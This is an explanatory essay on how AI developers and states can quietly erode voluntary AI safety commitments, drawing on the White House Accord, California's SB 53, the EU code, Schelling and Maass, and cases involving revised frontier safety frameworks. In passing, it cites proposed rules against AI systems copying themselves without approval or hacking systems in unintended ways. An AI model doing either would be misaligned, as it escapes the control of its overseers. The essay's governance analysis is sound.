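# Small, deniable breaches of AI safety norms by developers and states

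## What counts as sub-threshold defection from an AI safety norm?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems and several governments have made promises about safety. Developers have said they will test models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, and hold back any model whose risks they cannot control. Most of these promises are voluntary and loosely worded. One of the newest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. Under it, each company should bring in an independent external auditor. The broadcaster CNA (2026) reported that on 3 December the companies agreed to do so by the end of the month.

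Suppose a signatory signs an audit contract on 30 December with a firm that already does other work for it, gives the firm a week and access to one older model, and files away the clean report. (This example is invented, and no signatory has been accused of doing this.) The company has hired its auditor on time, so outsiders have no obvious ground for complaint, but they have not learned whether its safeguards work.

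A *norm* is a shared expectation about how actors ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. A *commitment* is a company's or state's stated promise, voluntary or binding, to follow a norm. The *response threshold* is the point at which other parties treat conduct as a violation and act on it. In game theory, a player defects by taking the benefits of cooperation without doing its part. *Sub-threshold defection* is conduct that defeats the purpose of a commitment while staying below the response threshold. It often stays there because of *deniability*, the ability to dispute whether an act happened, who did it, whether it was intended, or whether it broke the rule. The company with the one-week audit would dispute that it broke the rule, since nobody has written down what an audit must cover.

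The response threshold depends as much on who is watching as on the rule. It is fairly predictable for a statute that a prosecutor enforces, but for a promise that no one has the authority to judge, it varies with what rivals, journalists and officials will tolerate at the time. The same act can therefore pass unnoticed one year and cause a scandal the next.

### Four tests

Four questions sort most conduct:

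1. Was there a commitment, and did it cover this actor at the time?
2. Does the act defeat the purpose of the commitment?
3. Would other parties treat the act as a violation and respond?
4. Can the actor plausibly dispute the act, its authorship, its intent or the meaning of the rule?

The typical sub-threshold defection gets the answers yes, yes, no, yes.

Asking about the commitment removes a good deal at the start. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If Microsoft never hires an external auditor it may disappoint people, but it does not defect from the Accord. (Microsoft and Amazon did sign the commitments of 2023 and 2024, so they have other promises to keep.)

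Purpose is harder to judge, because people disagree about what a promise was for. But the Accord's signatories did state an aim. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the controls and audits should give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. A secret audit of one old model does little to give the public that confidence. The company could reply, correctly, that the text doesn't commit any signatory to publishing anything.

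In an **open violation**, other parties respond and the actor has no credible innocent explanation. A signatory that had no auditor on 1 January and admitted it would come close, though it is less certain that anyone would respond. A plain breach that everyone ignores is also below the response threshold, but it is not deniable and is easy to record.

In an **announced withdrawal**, the actor publicly ends the commitment. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In June 2026 he signed an order that brought back pre-release review in a voluntary form (PPC Land, 2026), and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). Both decisions were public, so nobody had to work out from scattered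 evidence whether the rule had changed, and critics could object the same day.

**Honest error** can look exactly like defection at first, so what the actor does next is a better test. A developer that misses a publication date because an evaluation failed, says so and publishes two weeks later has broken the letter of its promise but kept its purpose. The explanation becomes less credible if the developer still doesn't publish, or if its mistakes keep favoring a faster release. A single event seldom shows whether the error was honest, because honest and dishonest firms will offer the same explanation.

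A **legitimate revision** changes the commitment itself, openly and with reasons, before the developer does anything the old version would have forbidden. Developers need this freedom because they write safety rules for models that do not exist yet, and several have revised theirs. A revision's legitimacy is doubtful when it removes a safeguard shortly before the release of the model that would have triggered it, because the effect is the same as that of a breach.

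### The main norms in December 2026

Some norms are easier than others to breach while staying below the threshold. The table covers the five norms that matter most for developers. Military norms and the talks between the United States and China form a separate group. Several rows mention a *frontier safety framework*, which is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities require which safeguards.

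| Norm | Who is bound | How precise the duty is | Who judges a breach | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies by mid-2024, all by choice | Low: eight broad pledges, among them testing before release and public reporting | Nobody | Criticism |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 organisations, by choice | Medium: publish a framework with risk thresholds, which each organisation sets for itself | Nobody | Criticism |
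| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Providers that sign; the EU's AI Act binds the others too | High: detailed measures, documents and reporting deadlines | The European Commission, through its AI Office | No penalty under the code itself; fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above a compute threshold; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Mixed: exact on publication and incident reports, open on what the framework contains | California's attorney general, then a court | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
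| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, by choice | Low: four layers of control, with some dates since 3 December | Each company's own board committee | Criticism |

The 2023 commitments may no longer apply, and this uncertainty makes breaches easier to deny. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A signatory could now argue that SB 53 or the AI Act has ended them, while a critic could argue that neither law covers substantially the same issues.

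In Seoul the organisations went further and promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would stay below those thresholds, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This is a strong promise, but each organisation decides where its own thresholds lie and whether its safeguards are adequate. The signatories also exempted sensitive commercial information from their duty of openness.

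The EU code, by contrast, is voluntary but tied to binding law. Providers sign it because following it is a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A provider that drifts from the code must therefore answer to a regulator, and the Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2026.

### The White House Accord

The Accord is a one-page document, which Basu (2026) describes as deliberately light-touch in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump signed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "Super intelligence" in the Accord's title refers to AI in general. Trump prefers that term.

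The four layers of checks start at the bottom with a company's internal controls, which monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems. Next, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

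Banks and listed companies have used the same architecture for years, but the wording here is unusual. The four layers follow the phrase "we believe each company should implement". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment, observes that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can ever show a sentence worded that way to be false. The signatories use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

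This criticism applies to the operative sentence but not to the closing one, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) also reproduces a public post in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says that the leaders of the American labs "have committed to implementing robust internal controls". So the Accord probably passes the test of being a commitment, although a signatory in difficulty can still quote the weaker operative sentence.

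Much of the detail is missing. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists what the signatories left out:

- penalties, and a federal agency to supervise compliance
- qualifications and independence standards for auditors
- methods of testing
- a duty to publish the audits
- any rule on what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem

The agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", also doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls". The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky pointed this out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

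One legal route may remain, because US law forbids deceptive business practices and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated some broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deception. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

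The meeting of 3 December added dates. According to the White House statement that CNA quotes, the companies agreed to the following:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance with the Accord.

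Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of these dates as "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". Some of the requirements are much more specific than others. An outsider could in principle check whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company canemploy any process it likes and still meet the requirement to announce one, and each company writes its own minimum standards. A company whose board committee has not met by the end of January can reply that it aimed to. The dates make it harder for companies to do nothing, but they do little to constrain the quality of the work.

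### How SB 53 turns a promise into a duty

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (FLOP). This is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. "Large" developers, those whose revenue combined with their affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier safety framework.

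The duty to comply changes the legal position most. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked its reputation, but now the attorney general can take it to court. California lists the topics that a framework must address and requires the developer to follow what it wrote, so the state did not need to decide which capabilities are dangerous or which safeguards suffice.

Other provisions of the law rule out the easier excuses for a breach. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, so silent revision is unlawful. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there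 is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation. Outsiders have already invoked the law in complaints about developers' conduct.

The law is only as strict as the document the developer writes. A company that has promised never to release a model above a certain risk level must keep that promise, while a company that has promised to "consider appropriate mitigations" can comply by doing very little. Legal advisers will presumably notice this, and a vaguer framework may be the safest one for a company to publish. The maximum penalty for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the revenue threshold.

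### Why the wording stays loose

The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how drafters make a rule precise. They set one boundary where conduct is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly unacceptable, then narrow the gray area between them case by case. This is easier for a ban on AI systems copying themselves without approval, which concerns identifiable actions, than for a ban on "power-seeking", which might cover even a request for more computing power.

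The Accord does not precisely define "independent external auditor". The term clearly covers an outside body with full access and no financial tie to the company, and clearly excludes the company's own staff. It is less clear whether it covers a contractor with a narrow brief, a firm that earns most of its income from one client, or an evaluator who sees only finished models. A company can therefore weaken its audits in steps and defend each step as an audit. Anyone who objects must first establish what the rule means, then show that the company broke it. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the general point that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

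Still, a tighter text might have had fewer signatures. The six signatories disagreed openly about whether to slow AI development at all, and the president opposed new rules. Meta refused to sign the more exacting EU code, and xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the joint commitment a positive step in many ways. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the most prominent advocate of a slower pace, signed it and, by Basu's account, called it only "a start". National Law Review also makes a respectable technical case for general wording, arguing that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may age better than detailed instructions when the technology changes this fast.

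The terms a government can get from a company depend on what it can withhold. CFIUS obtains precise, enforceable terms because companies need its consent for their deals. The White House had no comparable leverage over the six companies in September and did not seek any. Legislators face a similar bargain. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to heavier liability. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that lets each developer write the rules it must follow.

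## How do small breaches wear down a norm when an open breach would not?

Most AI commitments are worded so loosely that a party can depart slightly from one without clearly breaking it. But other parties can often see these small departures and could object, so loose wording alone does not explain why they let the departures add up.

The nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In his example, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, which is not quite going in. If the parent accepts that, the child stands up, then wades deeper, and before long the parent is calling to it not to swim out of sight. Strategists call this *salami tactics*, which means gaining in small steps what others would resist if taken all at once.

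Schelling argues that breaches of a commitment draw no response below some threshold, because nobody can define commitments in every detail and enforcing them is burdensome. Where the threshold lies is usually unclear. A country won't start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, and people who guard their rights jealously still settle out of court.

An actor can use a small, deniable breach to test a commitment at little risk. It takes a small step and waits to see how others react. If someone objects, it says the step was an accident or nobody authorized it, and withdraws without openly backing down. If no one objects, it carries on or goes further, and now has a precedent.

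Suppose a developer has promised to give outside testers "adequate time" with each new model before release. It gives them six weeks with one model, five with the next and four with the one after, and blames the schedule for each cut. If the testers protest, the developer restores the week and has lost very little. If they don't, five weeks becomes the usual period, and the cut to four looks like a loss of one week rather than two.

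### Why the hard choice falls to the defender

In *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, the political scientist Richard Maass applies similar reasoning to the *gray zone*, which is hostile or rule-eroding conduct that goes beyond accepted competition but would not justify a forceful response. He identifies three features of such conduct between states.

Aggressors use unconventional means, such as propaganda, sabotage, cyberattacks and proxy forces, which prevailing norms do not treat as grounds for a military reply. They act ambiguously, so that the victim cannot prove who was responsible, or so that they can invoke one respected principle while violating another. For example, a state that spreads disinformation can appeal to freedom of speech. They also pursue limited ends that leave the victim's core interests alone, which makes a forceful reply look disproportionate.

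The victim of a small, deniable breach must either accept a small loss or escalate. The norm against armed attack was meant to restrain the aggressor, but it restrains the victim as well, because the victim would be the first to use open force. Ambiguity also slows the response, since government agencies may disagree about which of them should handle it. Other countries that fear a wider conflict may press the victim to accept the loss.

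A regulator, rival or evaluator that suspects a developer of keeping a promise in name only is in a similar position, at much lower stakes. It has to make the first public accusation, which it may be unable to prove, and an evaluator risks losing access to the developer's models. It can also look petty for quarreling over one week of testing. The developer can appeal to a competing principle by saying that security or trade secrets prevent it from publishing more. The Seoul commitments give it some support because they exempt sensitive commercial information.

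Maass also argues that a clear rule can create the gray zone beneath it. International criminal law defines an act of aggression as a use of armed force, so hostile conduct without armed force falls outside the definition, however much damage it does. He proposes widening the definition and making such methods harder to use. Precise AI rules have the same weakness. A model trained with slightly less computation than SB 53's threshold falls outside the law even if it is just as dangerous as one above it. When a rule is more precise, breaches are easier to prove, but developers also know exactly how far they can go.

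Maass's earlier article, *Salami Tactics* (2021), models a state's decision to begin such a campaign. Its basic unit is the fait accompli, a finished act that others must either accept or undo. The model yields five conditions that make a series of these attractive:

- retaliation would be costly
- reversal is unlikely
- a fait accompli is easy to carry out
- the actor can calm fears that it will take more later
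- further gains are possible

Most of these conditions can hold for a frontier developer. It decides when to release a model, so it can easily present others with a fait accompli, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. It can describe any shortcut as a one-off, then do a little less again with the next model. How much others lose by retaliating varies more. Critics lose little by publishing a criticism, whereas a government that relies on a developer's models would lose something by punishing it.

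### When is a response worth its cost?

Some invented numbers illustrate the defender's choice. Suppose that each breach does 3 units of harm, and that a response uses up 10 units of money, political capital and cooperation. If the breach was a one-off, there are no further breaches to prevent, and even undoing it completely would recover only 3 units, so a single breach is never worth answering for its own sake.

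Now suppose that the breach is the first step of a campaign, and that a response would prevent five more. The response then saves 5 × 3 = 15, which is more than it costs. But the responder doesn't know which of the two situations it is in. If it puts the probability of a campaign at *p*, it gains on average by responding only when

15*p* > 10, that is, when *p* > 10/15, or about 67%.

A responder who thinks a campaign more likely than not, at 60%, should therefore still do nothing, because the expected saving is only 9.

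An actor that openly took all six steps at once would do 18 units of harm. A response that could stop or reverse the breach would be worth 10 straight away, and nobody would need to guess what the actor planned to do next.

Deniability keeps *p* low because each breach comes with an innocent explanation that is plausible by itself. A commentary from CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, describes the same problem with violations of NATO airspace, where each incident could be an accident but the series looks sinister.

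A series of accidents becomes harder to believe as it grows, so waiting can help the responder recognize a campaign, but it also has a drawback. Suppose the responder initially thinks there is a 30% chance of a campaign, and that a campaigner is three times as likely as an honest firm to commit a breach. After each breach, the responder updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

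| Breaches so far | Breaches a response could still prevent | Harm it would save | Probability needed to justify it | Responder's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 83% | 79% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | No probability is high enough | 92% |

Each breach gives the responder stronger evidence of a campaign but leaves less harm to prevent. After three breaches the responder is 92% sure that it faces a campaign, but by then responding would cause more loss than it could prevent, even if the responder were certain. The developer therefore takes all six steps and does 18 units of harm. An immediate response would have limited the total loss to 13 units, including both the harm from the first breach and the loss from responding.

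Better evidence would have changed the outcome. If each breach were six times as likely to come from a campaigner, the responder's estimate after the first would be 72%, and it would act at once. The outcome also depends on the campaign ending. If there were always five more breaches to come, the responder would still need an estimate of 67% to act, and it would act after the second breach.

The example leaves out two things that matter in practice. First, many parties may share the harm while only one of them bears the loss from responding. If five parties shared the harm equally, each would save only 3 by stopping the whole campaign, so none would accept a loss of 10 to stop it, even if success were certain. This is probably the usual situation with AI safety norms, because the public bears much of the risk and no single rival or evaluator gains enough from enforcing them.

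Concern for reputation pushes toward responding. Schelling observes that a party that fails to honor one commitment makes its others less credible. If the responder loses 5 units of credibility by staying silent, it should respond when 15*p* + 5 > 10, so a probability just above 33% is enough. But deniability also reduces this loss, because a responder who can say that nothing clearly happened loses less credibility by doing nothing. Both sides may therefore welcome the violator's excuse.

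### How an unanswered breach becomes a precedent

The calculation treats every breach as equally harmful, but a tolerated breach also changes what people expect of the next one. Schelling compares this to squatters' rights, because the actor has established a practice and the commitment has narrowed to allow it. *Norm erosion* is the weakening of a norm as breaches become expected, accepted or copied.

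Those who are supposed to defend a norm often help to weaken it by denying that a breach took place, which gives the next violator a defense. Schelling recalls that the United States did not resist the building of the Berlin Wall, although some people had expected it to, and that American officials then argued that nobody had violated their country's essential rights. The argument was meant to limit the embarrassment, but it also narrowed the commitment. Similarly, if the White House declared that a one-week audit of one old model satisfied the Accord, perhaps only to avoid a quarrel, all six signatories could cite that declaration to justify equally limited audits.

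That audit is also an example of *norm evasion*, which means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The term comes from the political scientist Zoltán Búzás, whose book *Evading International Norms* (2021) deals with race and rights. Maass uses the term to explain why the gray zone exists. An evader has less to hide than a saboteur or a hacker, because it can admit the act, its responsibility and even its intent, and dispute only whether it broke the rule.

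Better evidence therefore does little to help a critic, who may already have all the facts. An evader can also keep praising the norm. Companies may all keep speaking of "independent audits" for years while the audits shrink, and someone who listened only to their statements would think the norm was still strong.

### How one developer's breach spreads to others

Other developers also watch what happens after a breach. A safeguard takes time and money, which a developer may be willing to spend only while its competitors do the same. Some frontier safety frameworks contain clauses that depend on what competitors do.

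The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple model of this kind of copying in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person joins in once a certain number of others have done so, and that number is the person's threshold. (Granovetter's threshold concerns when an actor copies a breach, and has nothing to do with the response threshold.)

Suppose that, of five developers, A relaxes a safeguard unprompted, B relaxes it once one other developer has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. A's decision leads B to relax it, which leads C to do the same, and so on until all five have relaxed it.

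If B waits for two others instead of one, A still relaxes the safeguard, but the process stops there because B and C are both waiting for a second developer to relax it. The five developers are almost as willing to relax as before, since the average number they wait for has risen only from 2 to 2.2, yet four of them keep the safeguard instead of none.

An observer could easily misread either outcome. The whole industry seems to have abandoned the norm in one case and to be firmly committed to it in the other, though the difference is that one firm is slightly more patient. The better outcome is also fragile. If a sixth developer entered the market without the safeguard, two firms would lack it, so B and C would relax, followed by D and E.

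Developers copy what they believe others have done, so a false rumor could start the copying just as a real breach could. Deniability can therefore either hinder or help the spread of breaches. Competitors can't copy an act that a developer hides completely, but if it acts openly and disputes only that it broke the rule, they learn both what it did and how to excuse it. This kind of norm evasion should therefore spread more easily than secret breaches.

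The model is only an illustration and can't be used to draw conclusions about AI companies, because nobody has measured their thresholds. It also assumes that no developer gains by keeping a safeguard that others have dropped, but a firm that sells to banks or hospitals might keep one because its competitors had dropped theirs.

### Do people fail to notice gradual misconduct?

The explanation so far assumes that the responder notices every breach and decides that none is worth answering. Another claim, from psychology, is that people fail to see misconduct when it grows slowly. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) tested this claim directly and reported large effects, but there is now good reason not to rely on them.

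Their first study had 76 participants, mostly students, split equally between two conditions. Each participant saw 16 pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was in it. For each picture, they could reject the estimate or sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. In the abrupt condition, the estimates were honest for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. In the gradual condition, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14 in round 11.

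Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved. The computer randomly checked one in ten estimates, and participants lost $5 if a checked estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate thus earned them 56 cents, against an expected penalty of 50 cents if it was too far off. The researchers meant this to resemble the position of an auditor paid by the client.

Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. Participants in the gradual condition approved 52% of them, compared with 24% in the abrupt condition. The gap was already there in round 11, when the approval rates were 26% and 3%. By round 16 they had risen to 61% and 37%, so some people in the abrupt condition may also have been getting used to the inflated figures.

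The second study, with 74 participants, found approval rates of 43% and 12% over two rounds. Participants then gave their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Those in the gradual condition guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The slow rise seems to have shifted what people believed, but their average guess was still well below the $14 that many of them had approved.

The failure to replicate these results badly undermines them. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Francesca Gino's co-authors report the sources of the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original results, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had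 never had the raw data. Other researchers have accused Gino of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a register of replication attempts, lists one attempt for this paper, which failed and may be the one Bazerman described.

One failed replication does not prove the effect is absent, but numbers from a paper that one of its two authors has disowned cannot support a claim about how regulators or journalists will react to AI developers.

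Related experiments on people's own cheating, rather than their tolerance of other people's, have produced conflicting results. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that gradually growing indiscretions make people less ethical through moral disengagement, the reasoning by which people make their misconduct seem acceptable to themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, participants whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. But Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, reports four experiments suggesting that people are more likely to jump straight into serious corruption than to slide into it gradually.

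The better evidence comes from a real organization, NASA. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how it came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but it did on earlier flights. Engineers analyzed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, the flights continued, and each safe return made that amount of damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, the engineers and managers were mostly following their organization's procedures, and nobody set out to weaken a safety standard.

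This is a single case, and Vaughan chose it because it ended in disaster. Many organizations probably tolerate similar deviations without harm, and those cases get less attention. Still, the case shows that a safety standard can wear down without anyone planning to weaken it.

The main question in the response-cost example is whether five more breaches are coming. They may come because a developer plans them or because its staff no longer see them as breaches. A responder who waits for proof of bad intent may wait forever while the breaches continue. Intent still matters for choosing the response, since a sincere organization may correct itself when someone points out the drift.

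### Why norms often survive breaches

Norms are often less fragile than all this suggests. People and states break most norms from time to time, yet many of those norms remain in force. One reason is that violators tend to defend themselves in the norm's own terms. The International Court of Justice said in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state that appears to break a rule, but appeals to an exception within the rule, confirms the rule rather than weakening it.

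States routinely claim that their use of force complies with the ban on aggressive war. Maass cites research by Lauren Sukin and Allen Weiner on the justifications for force that states submitted to the UN Security Council between 1945 and 2018. Nearly all of the states claimed to be responding to an attack. Some of these claims were surely false, but a state that falsely claims self-defense still accepts that it needs such a reason.

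By the same reasoning, a developer that insists its one-week audit was a real audit has conceded that it is required to do one. It can't easily say next year that the Accord never required anything, and its critics can challenge the quality of the audit without arguing again that the developer must do one.

The political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann developed this into a general account in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020). They distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. According to Maass's summary of their findings, parties to an application dispute argue about whether the norm fits the situation, what it requires there, or which of several norms should take priority. This can reinforce their agreement on the underlying principle, while attacks on the norm's validity are more dangerous.

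On this view, small, deniable breaches should damage a norm less than open rejection does. A developer that quietly runs a weak audit doesn't challenge the principle of outside audits, but one that announces that such audits are pointless, and faces no consequences, invites everyone to reconsider the principle. So an open breach does less damage than a quiet one only if other parties respond to it.

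But arguments about how a norm applies help it only if they produce a shared answer. A court can decide what a word in a statute means, which leaves the next party less room to dispute it. Under the Accord, each company decides for itself what the words mean, presumably in its own favor. Maass accepts that opponents of a norm may use such debates to narrow its scope, and one of the works he cites is about the definition of torture.

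The torture ban is a useful test because the United States weakened it after the attacks of September 2001 mainly by reinterpretation. Its government argued that its interrogation methods were lawful and did not claim a right to torture. *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), by Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink, found no effect on worldwide human rights trends, but it did find a harmful effect in states that had helped with the American program, especially those without strong domestic legal structures.

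Schmidt and Sikkink measured the norm's strength in four ways, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also use: whether states endorse the norm in words, whether third parties react to violations, whether states comply, and whether they build the norm into their laws and institutions. AI safety norms are well endorsed in words but unevenly built into laws and institutions, strongly in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act and weakly in the Accord. Because outsiders find compliance hard to observe, the earliest visible sign of erosion may be a change in how third parties react, such as silence about an act that drew criticism the year before.

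In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), a study of norms that collapsed, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue that noncompliance spreads when nobody punishes the first violators, which fits Granovetter's model well. Failing to answer a breach therefore matters most when other actors are watching and have a reason to copy it.

Salami tactics can also fail because the violator misjudges how large a breach will draw a response. Schelling's examples are the Soviet buildup in Cuba, which ended in the missile crisis of 1962, and the Korean War, which may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke the United States. An unclear threshold encourages probing but also makes it risky, particularly if the defender is known to react sometimes when it doesn't need to. An AI developer faces some of this risk too, since it cannot be sure which shortcut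 will cause a scandal.

The survival of other norms is reassuring only to the extent that AI norms resemble them. Treaties, courts, decades of practice, and neighboring norms such as sovereignty and human rights all support the bans on torture and aggressive war. The main AI commitments date from 2023 or later, and most have no comparable support. SB 53 and the EU code are better protected than the Accord, because a court or regulator can rule on a disputed meaning before the loosest reading becomes the usual one. If the Accord's signatories begin to run weak audits, only public criticism could stop them, and it would have to come before other companies copied them.

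## What have AI developers done, or been accused of doing, short of a clear violation?

Since early 2025, critics have accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI of falling short of their safety commitments. In most of these cases, outsiders could see that the company had changed a policy, published a report late or released a model without a particular assessment, and nobody disputes that it did. The two sides disagree about whether the commitment covered the act or was still in force at the time. Most known cases are therefore disputes about norm evasion rather than secret breaches, though this may only reflect which breaches outsiders can find.

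### Rewriting a promise before it falls due

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, in September 2023. The policy ties safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which rise with risk. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so "by the time we reach ASL-3".

The promise was sensible. A developer that defines a safety level only when it needs one will already have a finished model ready to sell, and will be tempted to set the threshold just above what that model can do.

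In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company had still not fully defined ASL-4. In 2023 it had promised both capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would put a model at that level, and "warning sign evaluations", which test whether a model is getting close. Its 2025 policy contained the thresholds but did not include the evaluations in detail.

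Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024 it had changed the system so that each level referred to a set of safeguards, and it no longer required itself to define levels in advance. It also denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold the company to its mission.

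Anthropic had clearly made a commitment, so the case depends on whether that commitment still applied in May 2025. The revision came seven months before the release, which counts in the company's favor.

Anthropic's openness about the change is harder to defend. Obsolete found that the main page listing past versions did not flag the dropped promise. A marked-up PDF linked from that page did discuss it, but hardly anyone would have come across the change by chance. Dropping the promise also partly undermined its purpose. When Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 safeguards on Claude Opus 4, outsiders had less to check this claim against than the 2023 promise would have given them.

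The case meets the last two tests for sub-threshold defection, because no authority responded and Anthropic had a plausible defense. It only partly meets the first two. It is probably fairest to call it a legitimate revision with poor notice.

A second complaint concerned the Trust. *Time* magazine had reported that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors. Obsolete took this as a sign that the Trust had fallen short, and Anthropic had not answered a question about it by publication. The evidence is thin, because the number of directors does not show how many the Trust chose.

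### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for classifying dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. It added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

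OpenAI has told its competitors in writing that it may relax a safeguard after one careless release by any of them. This is a threshold of the kind in Granovetter's model. The conditions attached limit the damage, particularly the duty to announce the change, but for most of them OpenAI itself judges whether it has complied.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its original policy, it promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if this meant pausing while others carried on. It dropped that promise in the third version. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), Anthropic now promises to consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

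The company also added commitments to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It justified the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, denied in an interview with *Time* that the change was a U-turn.

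Whether a published revision like this counts as defection depends on which commitment it is judged against. Judged against Anthropic's own policy, it is an announced withdrawal, because the company said what it was dropping and why. A developer that openly gives up a promise it does not expect to keep is also more honest than one that leaves the promise on its website and ignores it.

But an open withdrawal can still erode the norm. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, described in its newsletter item *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* how looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Anthropic's competitors can all make the same argument that it made about weaker competitors.

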